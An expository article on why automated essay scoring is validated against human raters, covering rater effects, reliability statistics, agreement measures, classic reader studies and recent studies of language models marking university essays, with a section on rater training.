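# Human expert ratings as the benchmark for automated essay scoring, and the role of rater training

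## Why essay-scoring software is checked against human raters

Automated essay scoring uses software to give an essay a score that stands in for a human reader's. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the American psychologist Ellis Page argued that computers could grade student essays and wrote a program, Project Essay Grade, to do it. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, dates the first use of automated scoring in high-stakes testing to 1999, when the business-school admission test GMAT began to use e-rater, a program from ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests. The main appeal of such software is that it can handle large numbers of essays. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and each wrote two essays, so ETS had over 1.3 million essays to score. Some tests, such as the Duolingo English Test, now rely on software alone, while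 TOEFL iBT combines a machine's score with a human's.

Until recently, nearly all of these systems worked in two stages. One algorithm turned the essay into numbers, called features: counts of grammatical errors, measures of vocabulary, the presence of a thesis statement. A second algorithm combined the features into a score, using weights fitted to match, as closely as possible, the scores human raters had given a large set of essays. A developer can now give the essay and the scoring instructions to a large language model instead, which saves much of the work of designing features by hand. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) see this saving as a large part of the appeal in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*.

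The usual way to check whether essay-scoring software gives good scores is to have trained raters score the same essays and see how close the software comes. In *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) found 30 studies from 2000 to 2020 that compared machine and human scores of second-language writing. Most of these studies compared the machine's overall score with a trained rater's overall score. The human score in such a comparison is called the reference score, benchmark or "gold standard".

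### An essay has no answer key

A scanner can score a multiple-choice test because the test's makers decide in advance which answers are correct. Essays can't be scored this way, since nobody can write out the right essay beforehand. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) explains that when test takers construct an answer instead of picking one, there is usually no unambiguous right or wrong, so somebody must rate how much skill the answer shows.

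Barkaoui and Woodworth argue that a reader's response is an authentic criterion for a text because people write to be read. Course grades and other tests are useful as a cross-check, but a course grade also reflects attendance, homework and much else that is not in the essay.

One reader's opinion is a poor benchmark, so testing programmes use several methods to make human scores more reliable. The first is the rubric, a written description of what each score point requires. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from the American testing consultancy Center for Assessment, includes a rubric that originally required "a thorough and accurate explanation with at least two details" in clear support of the argument for a score of 3. In the revised version, a response earned the 3 if it "includes the required concept and provides two supporting details".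 Changes of this kind raised agreement among raters by up to 30%. Raters agree more when they have less to judge, and counting details takes less judgement than assessing thoroughness. But if the test was partly meant to measure thoroughness, the new rubric probably measures less of it.

Raters then get anchor essays, which ETS calls exemplars. These are sample essays with agreed scores that show what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Knowing the subject does not by itself make someone a rater, as ETS (2010) stressed, so programmes train recruits with these materials and usually give them a qualifying test.

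During live scoring, many programmes use double scoring, in which two raters score the same essay without seeing each other's scores. If they disagree, an adjudication rule determines what happens next. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a typical one. Two raters scored every essay that the state sent for human scoring, on a 0 to 3 scale for ideas and a 0 to 2 scale for conventions. If their scores on either scale differed by more than a point, an expert rater scored the essay, and the expert's score, doubled, replaced the sum of the other two. Under this rule, a 2 and a 3 are accepted without anyone deciding which is right.

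Supervisors can also add seeded essays, whose scores experts have agreed in advance, to a rater's normal pile without saying which ones they are. Because seeding compares raters with the experts instead of with each other, it can reveal shared drift from the standard that double scoring would miss. Neither method will reveal errors in the experts' own scores.

### How trained raters go wrong

Large programmes hire hundreds or thousands of raters. Palermo (2022) notes that even after training on rubrics and anchor essays, raters sometimes score a response higher or lower than it deserves. Some of these errors are slips. Others are systematic and are called rater effects, four of which are discussed often.

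Severity, a rater's tendency to give consistently low scores (leniency is the opposite), shows in the rater's average. Central tendency, which Zhang lists as "scale shrinkage", is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. A rater with this habit can have a normal average, so the habit shows only in the narrow spread of the scores.

Halo occurs when a rater's impression of one quality affects their judgement of the others, so that an essay with elegant sentences also gets a high mark for its argument. It is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay scorers, therefore defines halo as the correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the writers' real abilities explain. Estimating it requires a statistical model.

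Drift is a change in a rater's standards over time. A supervisor can detect it by mixing in essays of the same quality in the first and fourth weeks and comparing their scores. Zhang also lists inconsistency, stereotypes about groups of students, and the influence of whatever the rater read just before.

Double scoring detects a severe rater when the other rater is not severe, because their scores differ, but it cannot detect severity that both raters share equally.

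### True scores and reliability

The standard way to reason about rater error is a very simple model from classical test theory. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, writes the score that rater $j$ gives essay $i$ as

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $T_i$ is the essay's true score and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the rater's error. The true score is the average an essay would get from all the qualified raters who might have scored it. The model assumes that errors average out to zero, that they have nothing to do with the true score, and that one rater's error on an essay is unrelated to another's. The last assumption carries most of the weight.

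Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The reliability $\rho_1$ can be estimated even though nobody can observe $T$. If two raters' errors are unrelated, their scores have only $T$ in common, so the covariance of the scores is $\sigma_T^2$. If the errors are also equally large, the correlation between the scores is exactly $\rho_1$. Double scoring is therefore useful to statisticians even where no one plans to adjudicate anything, because reliability can't be estimated this way from one score per essay.

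Averaging helps. With $k$ raters the true score stays put and the error variance falls to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/k$. Put that into the ratio, rearrange, and the result is the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) uses data from an English test for schoolchildren in which 568 test takers had two human scores. On one task, a description of a picture scored from 0 to 2, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.823. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of two such raters would have a reliability of 0.90, and an average of four would reach 0.95. The second rater adds considerably more reliability than the third and fourth together, which helps explain why programmes so often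 stop at two.

Highly reliable scores can still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* describes a related statistic, the reproducibility of a score when the same judge scores again, as "consistency, not correctness". The true score has the same limit because it is defined as an average over raters. It therefore includes any mistake that every qualified rater makes, and the model does not identify it as a mistake.

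### Three measures of agreement

Developers mainly use three statistics to compare a machine's scores with a human's, or one human's scores with another's. Suppose raters A and B score six essays on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays with identical scores:

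$$\text{EA} = \frac{\text{number of essays with } a_i = b_i}{n}$$

The two raters agree exactly on 4 of the 6 essays, or 67%. This measure is easy to understand, but it can easily mislead. If B's six scores were assigned to the essays at random, the raters would still agree on 25% of them on average. The measure also counts a one-point difference the same as a three-point difference.

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the gap between the two average scores, divided by the spread of the scores:

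$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s}$$

For $s$, some programmes use the standard deviation of the human scores, while others, including Texas, pool the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. A's average is 2.50, B's is 2.83 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.01, so the SMD is 0.33. If B were a machine, its scores would be about a third of a standard deviation too high, more than double the gap that testing programmes usually allow. The SMD compares only averages, so it would be zero if one rater gave two essays 1 and 4 and another gave them 4 and 1.

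Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the statistic that most research papers report. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement to expect by chance, and it squares the size of each gap, so a two-point miss costs four times as much as a one-point miss:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (a_i - b_j)^2}$$

In the top half, the raters differ by one point on two of the six essays, so the average squared gap is 2/6, or 0.33. The bottom half pairs each of A's six scores with each of B's six, and the 36 squared gaps add up to 78, an average of 2.17. QWK is then 1 − 0.33/2.17, about 0.85. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, gives the more common version of the formula, which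 uses a table of weights, $w_{ij} = 1 - \left(\frac{i-j}{n-1}\right)^2$, where $n$ is now the number of score points. Both versions give the same result. Plain kappa, which corrects exact agreement for chance and gives no credit for near misses, is only 0.56 for these six essays.

Uto uses an approximation that shows what goes into a QWK:

$$\text{QWK} \approx r \cdot \frac{2\sigma_a\sigma_b}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + (\mu_a - \mu_b)^2}$$

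The first factor is the ordinary correlation. The second falls below 1 when the two raters have different averages ($\mu$) or different spreads ($\sigma$). For the six essays, the factors are 0.90 and 0.94, so most of the shortfall comes from imperfect correlation and the rest from B's higher average and slightly wider spread.

QWK depends partly on how widely the essays' scores are spread. Doewes and colleagues give the example of two raters who score three essays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, for a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to 0.78, even though their disagreements are the same as before. The wider spread raises the disagreement expected by chance, which makes the same disagreements look smaller. A QWK from a test with a wide mix of writers is therefore not directly comparable with one from a class of similar students.

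*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) raises another limitation, which is that QWK treats the human score as ground truth. If the rater makes a mistake and the machine does not, the disagreement still counts against the machine.

### From agreement to a score someone can use

Test designers use the term "validity argument" for the chain of claims and evidence that leads from a score to its use. For a machine-scored essay, the chain has four steps.

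1. The human scores reflect the rubric, and through it the skill the test is meant to measure.
2. The machine reproduces the human scores.
3. The result holds for new essays and new prompts (a prompt is the question the essay answers).
4. The score supports the decision made with it, such as a university place or a remedial class.

Exact agreement, SMD and QWK are evidence for the second step. Researchers and vendors often present them as if they covered all four.

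A strong correlation between machine and human scores does not show that they measure the same thing. ETS points out that reading and mathematics scores, which measure different skills, often correlate strongly too. ETS also notes that if a programme assigns raters to essays at random, the difference between two humans' scores reflects the raters' individual quirks and is related to students' characteristics only by chance. The difference between a human's score and a machine's includes those quirks and possibly a systematic part as well. A machine can therefore match humans as closely as they match each other and still score one kind of student too low.

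Wools, Molenaar and Hopster-den Otter, in *The Validity of Technology Enhanced Assessments*, say the main worries with new testing technology are the scoring of responses and the generalisation from those scores to other tasks. For essay software, there is some evidence to justify the second worry. Barkaoui and Woodworth compared e-rater's scores with human ratings of particular features of the writing in 192 essays, which 48 learners of English wrote for two types of TOEFL task before and after a period of language study. How closely the scores matched the ratings varied with the type of task, and the match tended to be stronger for essays written after the period of study. The study is small, but a match that varies in this way is a poor basis for predicting how well the software will score essays on a new prompt.

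Unusual essays are an even harder test for the software. Zhang describes a 2001 experiment in which researchers tried to fool an early version of e-rater. It gave the top score to a very long essay that contained several paragraphs repeated 37 times, while human raters gave the same essay the lowest possible score. ETS later fixed this flaw. Agreement statistics from ordinary essays would not have revealed it, because students don't write that way until they learn that it raises their scores.

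At the fourth step, the standard depends on the stakes, so the same software could meet it for one use and not for another. Zhang (2013) thought machine scores were defensible on their own for low-stakes uses like practice tests, but that the technology was too immature to be the only scorer when the result decides someone's admission.

An error in rater training, the first step, carries through all the later ones. Suppose the trainer believes that an essay without a formal conclusion should lose a point, although the rubric contains no such rule. The raters all learn to deduct the point, so they agree with each other and double scoring doesn't reveal the error. Seeded essays don't reveal it either if the trainer helped to score them. Software fitted to these scores also deducts the point, including on new essays and prompts, and agrees closely with the raters. As a result, some students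 who should have narrowly passed fail, and none of the statistics collected along the way shows a problem.

The true-score model makes it possible to put numbers on this. Write $R$ for the score that a faithful reading of the rubric would give, $b$ for the error that all the raters share on an essay, and $\varepsilon$ for each rater's own error:

$$X = R + b + \varepsilon, \qquad T = R + b$$

Suppose the rubric score $R$ has a variance of 1.0, the error $b$ that raters share has a variance of 0.2, and each rater's own error $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 0.3, all uncorrelated. Without the shared error, two raters' scores would correlate at 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. With it, they correlate at 1.2/1.5, or 0.80. The shared error therefore raises measured reliability even though it makes the raters worse at applying the rubric. Averaging ten raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.98, but the rubric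 score accounts for only 81% of the average's variance. Adding more raters can never raise that share above 83%, because averaging does not remove the shared error.

Raters' individual slips and their shared errors affect essay-scoring software differently. Uto's account of how developers fit these systems explains why. A model that minimises squared error ends up predicting the average score that raters would give to an essay of that kind, so over thousands of essays the individual slips tend to cancel out. A shared error does not cancel out because it shifts scores in the same direction every time, and the model cannot distinguish it from the rubric.

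ETS concludes that the evidence for machine scores "can often be no stronger than the evidence for the human ratings", and that testing programmes should establish the human ratings first. Zhang notes that the measurement researcher Isaac Bejar called the appraisal of the human ratings a "first-order validity argument". Without that appraisal, everything built on the ratings is open to question.

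Studies often leave out information about the human raters, sometimes because none is available. Essay-BR, a public collection of Brazilian practice essays, has one set of human scores per essay and no record of who the raters were or how they worked. *LLM Judges as Raters* relies on this collection and uses the human scores only to set the zero point of its severity scale. Comparisons between language models are still valid under this approach, but any claim that a model is more severe than "the human standard" depends on a standard nobody can inspect.

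## Experts without shared training: reader studies of the 1960s and university markers in 2026

Expert raters do not necessarily give good scores. The classic evidence is an ETS study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), in which 53 distinguished readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers wanted to see how opinions differ in "uncontrolled grading", so they did not try to bring the readers to a common standard.

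The median correlation between readers was 0.31. There were nine possible grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades. No paper received fewer than five.

That count of different grades depends partly on how many people are grading. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 2 points and readers' errors follow a bell curve. If readers' grades correlate at 0.31, 53 readers will give a middling paper about eight different grades, and even at a correlation of 0.80 they will give it about five. The correlation is the fairer measure because it does not change with the number of readers.

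### How many readers it takes

The obvious remedy is to average several readers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two readers who correlate at 0.31 have an average with a reliability of only 0.47. It takes nine to reach 0.80:

$$\rho_9 = \frac{9 \times 0.31}{1 + 8 \times 0.31} = 0.80$$

Nine readings per essay would be impractical for a large test. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) describes a test in which about 80,000 candidates for American colleges wrote a 20-minute essay. Each reported score was the sum of two readings, and 145 readers finished within a week, at about 1,100 readings each. Nine readings per essay would have required nearly 5,000 from each reader. Two readings reach a reliability of 0.80 only if the readers correlate at 0.67. Experiments are needed to determine how far training can raise the correlation from 0.31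 toward 0.67.

Averaging is also limited because the formula holds only if readers' errors are unrelated, and Diederich and colleagues found that some were related. More than half of the variability in the grades came from random variation or individual readers' private tastes, which averaging removes. The rest included substantial agreement about the papers' general merit, but also five "schools of thought". The researchers found these with factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour.

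Nine readers who all care most about ideas will agree well with one another, so their average will be very reliable. The average of nine readers who care most about mechanics will also be reliable, but it will rank the papers somewhat differently. The true score therefore depends on which readers count as qualified. Profession is a poor guide to choosing them, since readers in each of the other fields agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

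It is debatable whether a school of thought is an error. The writing scholar Bob Broad charged that the 1961 study "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Haswell admits to having made similar criticisms but now finds them unfair to Diederich, who later built a scoring scale from the factors and meant it as a "common vocabulary" for teachers who disagreed. Either way, someone has to decide how much each quality counts. With a rubric and training, that decision is made openly, whereas with an average of untrained readers it depends on who happens to be on the panel.

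### Project Essay Grade and the pooled judge

Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes a first trial on 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 of an American high school. At least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of each essay, and the program had to predict their combined judgement.

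Page coined the words "trin" and "prox". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Clerical workers punched the essays onto cards, the program measured 30 proxes in each essay, and multiple regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgements. The best single predictors were the variation in word length, which correlated with the judgements at 0.53, and the average word length, at 0.51. The use of words from a list of common ones correlated negatively, at −0.48.

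The weighted proxes correlated with the pooled judgement at 0.71. This is slightly inflated because the weights were fitted to the same essays, and the usual correction for 30 proxes and 272 essays lowers it to about 0.66. Page also ran a stricter test, deriving the weights from 138 essays and applying them to 138 essays by other students. He reported the results in a table headed "Which One is the Computer?", which identified four teachers and the program only as judges A to E. The ten correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page considered the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes.

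The standard was modest, since the teachers correlated with one another at only about 0.5. But the average of four such teachers has a reliability of 0.80, which makes it a much better target than any one of them. A fifth teacher would correlate with that average at only about 0.63. By May 1967 the project had raised its own correlation from 0.71 to about 0.77, and Page concluded that the newest programs apparently did better than an individual expert teacher. This is arithmetically plausible because individual teachers' quirks largely cancel out in the average.

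In 1966 Page brought together 32 highly qualified English teachers from Connecticut schools. Eight of them independently rated each of 256 essays on five traits, using a five-point scale. The second column of figures below gives the reliability of one teacher, calculated from the reliability of the eight together by applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse.

| Trait | Reliability of eight teachers | Implied reliability of one teacher | Program's correlation with the eight | Same, corrected for the teachers' unreliability |
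|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Organisation | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Style | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mechanics | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Creativity | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The raters were all English teachers from one state and worked from rating instructions, but on most traits they agreed with one another about as little as Diederich's mixed panel had. Critics had predicted that a computer would fail on creativity. Page noted that creativity was as predictable as the other traits after the correction, and he blamed the program's apparent difficulty with it on the human ratings.

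The correction assumes that the teachers were all trying to measure the same creativity and that their errors were random. If some of them meant originality and others meant vivid language, there was no single quality for the program to predict. The proxes are also a strange basis for judging creativity, because Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order, so a scrambled essay would have scored about as well as the original. The program still came close to the pooled ratings, which suggests that experts' judgements correlate strongly with vocabulary and length, whatever else goes into them.

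Pooling ratings can't remove a preference that all the readers share, and a preference for longer essays may be one. Education Week (1995), reporting on a later version of Page's program, mentions that raters tend to give longer essays higher scores.

Pooling has one advantage over training. Pooled ratings from nine untrained readers who correlate at 0.31 are as reliable (0.80) as those from two trained readers who correlate at 0.67. The nine learned to judge writing in different places, so their errors are more likely to be independent and cancel out. If the two had the same trainer, part of their agreement may come from the trainer's own error. The trained readers are still more likely to be applying the rubric.

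### Physics essays at Durham

Nearly sixty years after Page's trials, five markers at Durham University in England agreed with one another far less than any of the 1960s readers did. They independently marked scripts from a physics module for *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). Each script contained five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. The markers marked out of 100 in steps of five. All had experience of the module, and they had a written guide listing course content and ideas a student might include. The study describes no joint practice with feedback and no qualifying test.

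The average rank correlation between two markers, which measures how similarly they ordered the scripts, was 0.054, and the reliability of a single marker was 0.035. Two markers' marks for the same script differed by 6.84 on average, and the standard deviation of all the marks was 6.1. If marks follow a bell curve with that spread, two marks picked at random will differ by about 6.9 on average, so the markers were about as far apart on the same script as they would have been on two unrelated scripts.

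Averaging five markers helps, but not much:

$$\rho_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.035}{1 + 4 \times 0.035} \approx 0.15$$

This limits how well any software can appear to do. A perfect scorer, one that gave every script its true score, would correlate with the five-marker average at the square root of the average's reliability, because the rest of the average is noise. Here that ceiling is √0.15, or about 0.39. Starting from the rank correlation of 0.054 instead gives a ceiling of about 0.47. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the single-marker reliability runs from −0.01 to 0.11, and 0.11 would put the ceiling at 0.62. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 110 markers like these.

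Yeadon and colleagues then asked five large language models to mark the same essays. Without guidance the models marked harshly, averaging 52.4 against the humans' 66.3. When the researchers added the markers' guidance and five marked example scripts ranging from weak to strong, the models' average rose to 64.0. The difference between the "committee" mark, an average of the five models, and the human average fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. A 3.2-mark difference is less than half the typical gap between two human markers, but it does not by itself show that the models marked better than the humans.

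The committee's marks did not separate good scripts from bad ones. Their rank correlation with the human average was 0.088 without guidance and 0.034 with the examples, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers warn that a model can come close to a weak benchmark by matching the distribution of the benchmark's marks. They give the example of five essays marked 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same marks in reverse order has exactly the right average and spread but ranks the essays backwards.

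By a rough calculation, the committee of language models' 3.2 means little. On the Durham figures, the five-marker averages for different scripts have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so a program that ignored the essays and gave every script a 66 would do better, missing by only about 2.3 marks. Comparing the 3.2 with the 6.84 marks between two humans also favours the committee, because the average of five markers varies less than a single marker's score and is easier to stay close to.

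The essay data cannot show that the models are poor markers either. Claude Opus 4.5, working without guidance, had the highest rank correlation with the human average, at 0.154. The 95% interval, from −0.10 to 0.39, includes both the value expected from no skill and the value expected from a perfect scorer. Yeadon and colleagues sensibly conclude that a department should find out whether its human markers can rank the work consistently before it asks whether software can.

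### One mark each at three universities

Most universities could not run that check on their existing records, because each piece of work has only one final mark. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, for which they collected 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham. Academic staff had marked the work in the ordinary way for students' degrees, and each assignment had a single moderated mark.

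The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 27 versions of the marking prompt, varying the detail of the rubric, the information about how marks are usually distributed, and the way the model was to reach its mark. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best version for each model and tested that version on the remaining 608.

Agreement depended on the model, the prompt and the university, and no choice was best everywhere. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Giving the models the university's full rubric helped none of them and made Gemini's marks worse by 1.26 on average.

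Averaging the three models did not reliably beat the best single model because their errors tended to run in the same direction, just as pooling fails with readers who share a preference. All three marked too high or all three marked too low on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. They also compressed marks towards the middle of the scale, putting two assignments only about 2.5 to 3 marks apart where human markers put them ten marks apart.

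This agreement is hard to judge because the researchers could not measure how well a second human marker would have agreed with the first. They cite earlier studies of British psychology degrees in which correlations between pairs of markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best rank correlation at Cambridge was 0.68, for the average of the three models. If Cambridge's markers would have correlated with each other at only 0.47, even a perfect scorer could expect a correlation of only about 0.69 with their marks, and the models came close to that maximum. If the markers would have correlated at 0.93, the maximum was 0.96 and the models fell well short of it.

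### Narrow grades or missing training?

Besides the lack of training, similarity among the essays may also help explain these low correlations. Reliability depends on how much the essays differ relative to the raters' errors, so it falls when the essays are much alike, even if the raters are no worse. The Durham figures imply that each marker's errors had a standard deviation of about 6.0 marks, while the scripts' true scores had one of only about 1.1. If the same markers had made the same errors on scripts whose true scores had a standard deviation of 12, their reliability would have been 0.80.

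This explains much of the low reliability at Durham. Training that cut the markers' errors by two thirds would still leave a reliability of only about 0.25 if the scripts' true scores stayed that close together. But the 1.1 depends on the markers as well as the essays, because it measures only the differences that these five markers agreed on. British markers who keep most of their marks between 60 and 72 may be looking at essays that really are alike, or they may be avoiding the ends of the scale, a habit that training can address. Marking in steps of five adds to the problem by producing many ties.

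The Durham study also had three markers score 1,400 plots from a laboratory course on a general scale from 0 to 5, with no specific mark scheme. Their scores for individual plots correlated at about 0.8. The human marks for whole sets of plots had a standard deviation of 21.8 percentage points, more than three times that of the essays. People can evidently agree without a detailed scheme when the work varies widely in quality. But plots also have axes, labels and units that anyone can check, so the wide range of quality can't fully explain the agreement.

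The readers in Diederich's 1961 study disagreed because they had different ideas of good writing and nobody had asked them to settle on one. A narrow range of grades cannot explain the disagreement, because the papers came from freshmen of "widely varying ability" and the readers used the whole scale.

If a narrow range of grades were the main cause of low agreement, the university with the widest spread of marks should have the highest agreement of the three. The last column below shows what the reliability of one marker would be at each university if markers everywhere made errors as large as those at Durham.

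| University | Assignments tested | Standard deviation of human marks | Best QWK between machine and human | Reliability of one marker with Durham-sized errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 9.0 | 0.616 | 0.56 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 7.0 | 0.420 | 0.27 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 11.2 | 0.345 | 0.71 |

Manchester Metropolitan had the widest spread of marks and the lowest agreement. Agreement was low partly because the models pull marks towards the middle, which causes larger errors where many students are far from it. The models' average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, but Corsi and colleagues found that the different mix of grades accounted for only 0.4 of that difference. Even among assignments that human markers had placed in the 60s, the error was more than twice as large at Manchester Metropolitan.

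The remaining gap could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marks. For example, if markers in different modules at Manchester Metropolitan applied different standards, that would both widen the spread of marks and lower the agreement. The study cannot separate these explanations because each assignment has only one human mark. A second, independent human mark on even a sample of the assignments would show how much of the disagreement comes from the human markers.

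## What rater training consists of, and what experiments show it changes

Readers' scores in Diederich's 1961 study correlated at only 0.31. Two readers' scores must correlate at about 0.67 for their combined score to have a reliability of 0.80. Testing programmes rely on training to close most of that gap.

### From the rubric to live scoring

A programme needs essays with agreed scores before it can train raters. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers (2010), in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*, describe how the testing company Pearson produced them for an American state's writing test. At least three members of a committee independently scored each of 600 randomly chosen essays, and the committee then met to agree on a score for each. Some programmes instead leave the final decision to one senior examiner.

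McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, sets out the usual steps from there. McClellan ran the research on human scoring at ETS.

1. Raters study the rubric, often with notes on how it applies to the particular prompt.
2. They read anchor essays and the reasons for each essay's score.
3. They score practice essays on their own. The trainer then asks everyone for their scores, reveals the agreed score and explains it. Online courses use written commentaries instead of a discussion.
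4. They take a certification test alone. Anyone who fails gets more training and one more attempt, and a second failure rules the rater out for that shift.
5. At the start of every later shift they take a calibration test, usually a shorter version of the certification test.
6. During live scoring, an experienced rater called a scoring leader supervises a team of six to ten. The leader rescores a random sample of each rater's work, which is known as backscoring, and checks the scores they give to seeded essays.
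7. When the leader finds mistakes, the two of them discuss the rubric and the leader backscores more of that rater's essays. If the problem persists, the programme can dismiss the rater, cancel all of their scores and have others score the essays again.

McClellan adds a check for changes in scoring between years, called trend scoring, in which current raters rescore essays from an earlier test. If the new scores differ from the originals, the programme looks for the cause, such as new training materials or a different mix of raters.

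On a six-point scale, a programme may pass raters who match the agreed score on only 25 of 50 essays, provided they miss by more than a point on no more than two. The limit on large misses is the harder condition to meet by giving middle scores. If the 50 essays were spread evenly over the six points, a rater who gave every essay a 3 would match about 8 of them and miss by more than a point on about 25.

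A rater who only just passes is not very reliable. Such a rater matches 50% of the agreed scores, misses 46% by one point and 4% by two, so the average squared error is 0.62. If the rater's scores and the agreed scores have the same average and both have a standard deviation of one point, their correlation is about 0.69. The scores of two such raters, with independent errors, would correlate at only 0.69², or 0.48. To reach a correlation of 0.67 between raters, a programme needs most of them to do much better than the minimum.

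Pearson instead required raters to match the consensus on 70% of the essays in at least one of three sets of ten, scored on a four-point scale. Of the 120 raters Wolfe and colleagues studied, 98% met this requirement. The same raters then scored 400 essays and matched the consensus on only 57% to 58% of them.

Part of the drop comes from the rule itself, because raters get three attempts at a short test and can pass by luck. A rater who matches 57% of essays in the long run has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least 7 out of 10 in one of three sets. For 98% to pass, raters would have needed to match about 73% of the qualifying essays, so those essays were probably easier than the 400. McClellan describes a similar problem with seeded essays, which experts pick as clear examples of a score, leaving out the borderline cases that raters find hardest. Raters are therefore probably less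 accurate on live essays than on certification tests and seeded essays.

### Teaching raters about errors or about the standard

In most of the early research on rater training, psychologists were trying to help managers judge employees and students judge teachers more accurately, rather than help raters score essays. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014), a University of Georgia doctoral dissertation, reviews this work and describes two approaches.

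Rater-error training teaches raters to recognise and avoid the score patterns that halo, leniency, central tendency and similar habits produce. Frame-of-reference training instead teaches the scoring standard: raters learn which qualities to judge, see examples of weak, middling and strong work on each one, and practise applying the scale. Training with a testing programme's anchor and practice essays is frame-of-reference training.

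Rater-error training can make scores less accurate, because the score patterns it teaches raters to avoid can be correct. Suppose a student's essay deserves a 4 for ideas, a 4 for organisation and a 4 for style. A rater who has just learned to avoid halo may lower one of the scores to make them look less alike.

Something like this seems to have happened in a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence. They randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to rater-error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, or no training, and had them rate two instructors on 13 qualities. The students who had learned about rater errors showed less leniency and halo than the others, but their ratings were significantly less accurate than everyone else's, including the untrained students'.

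In 1984 Pulakos ran a similar experiment with 108 undergraduates, who watched five videos of managers dealing with employees. The training lasted 75 minutes. Students who had only rater-error training were the least accurate. Raczynski reports that frame-of-reference training alone worked best, whereas Wolfe and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence for combining the two methods. In 1994 Woehr and Huffcutt pooled 29 studies and found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. The more recent view in personnel psychology is similar. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues write in *Beyond rating accuracy* that frame-of-reference training improves ratings in many organisational settings.

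There is less evidence of this kind for essays. *Investigating the Impact of Rater Training on Rater Errors* (Sata and Karakaya, 2022) compared trained and untrained raters, all student teachers of English at a Turkish university who had never scored essays. Both groups spent three one-hour sessions learning about the rubric, and one group then had training that combined both methods. The groups had scored alike beforehand, but afterwards the trained group showed less severity, leniency, central tendency and halo.

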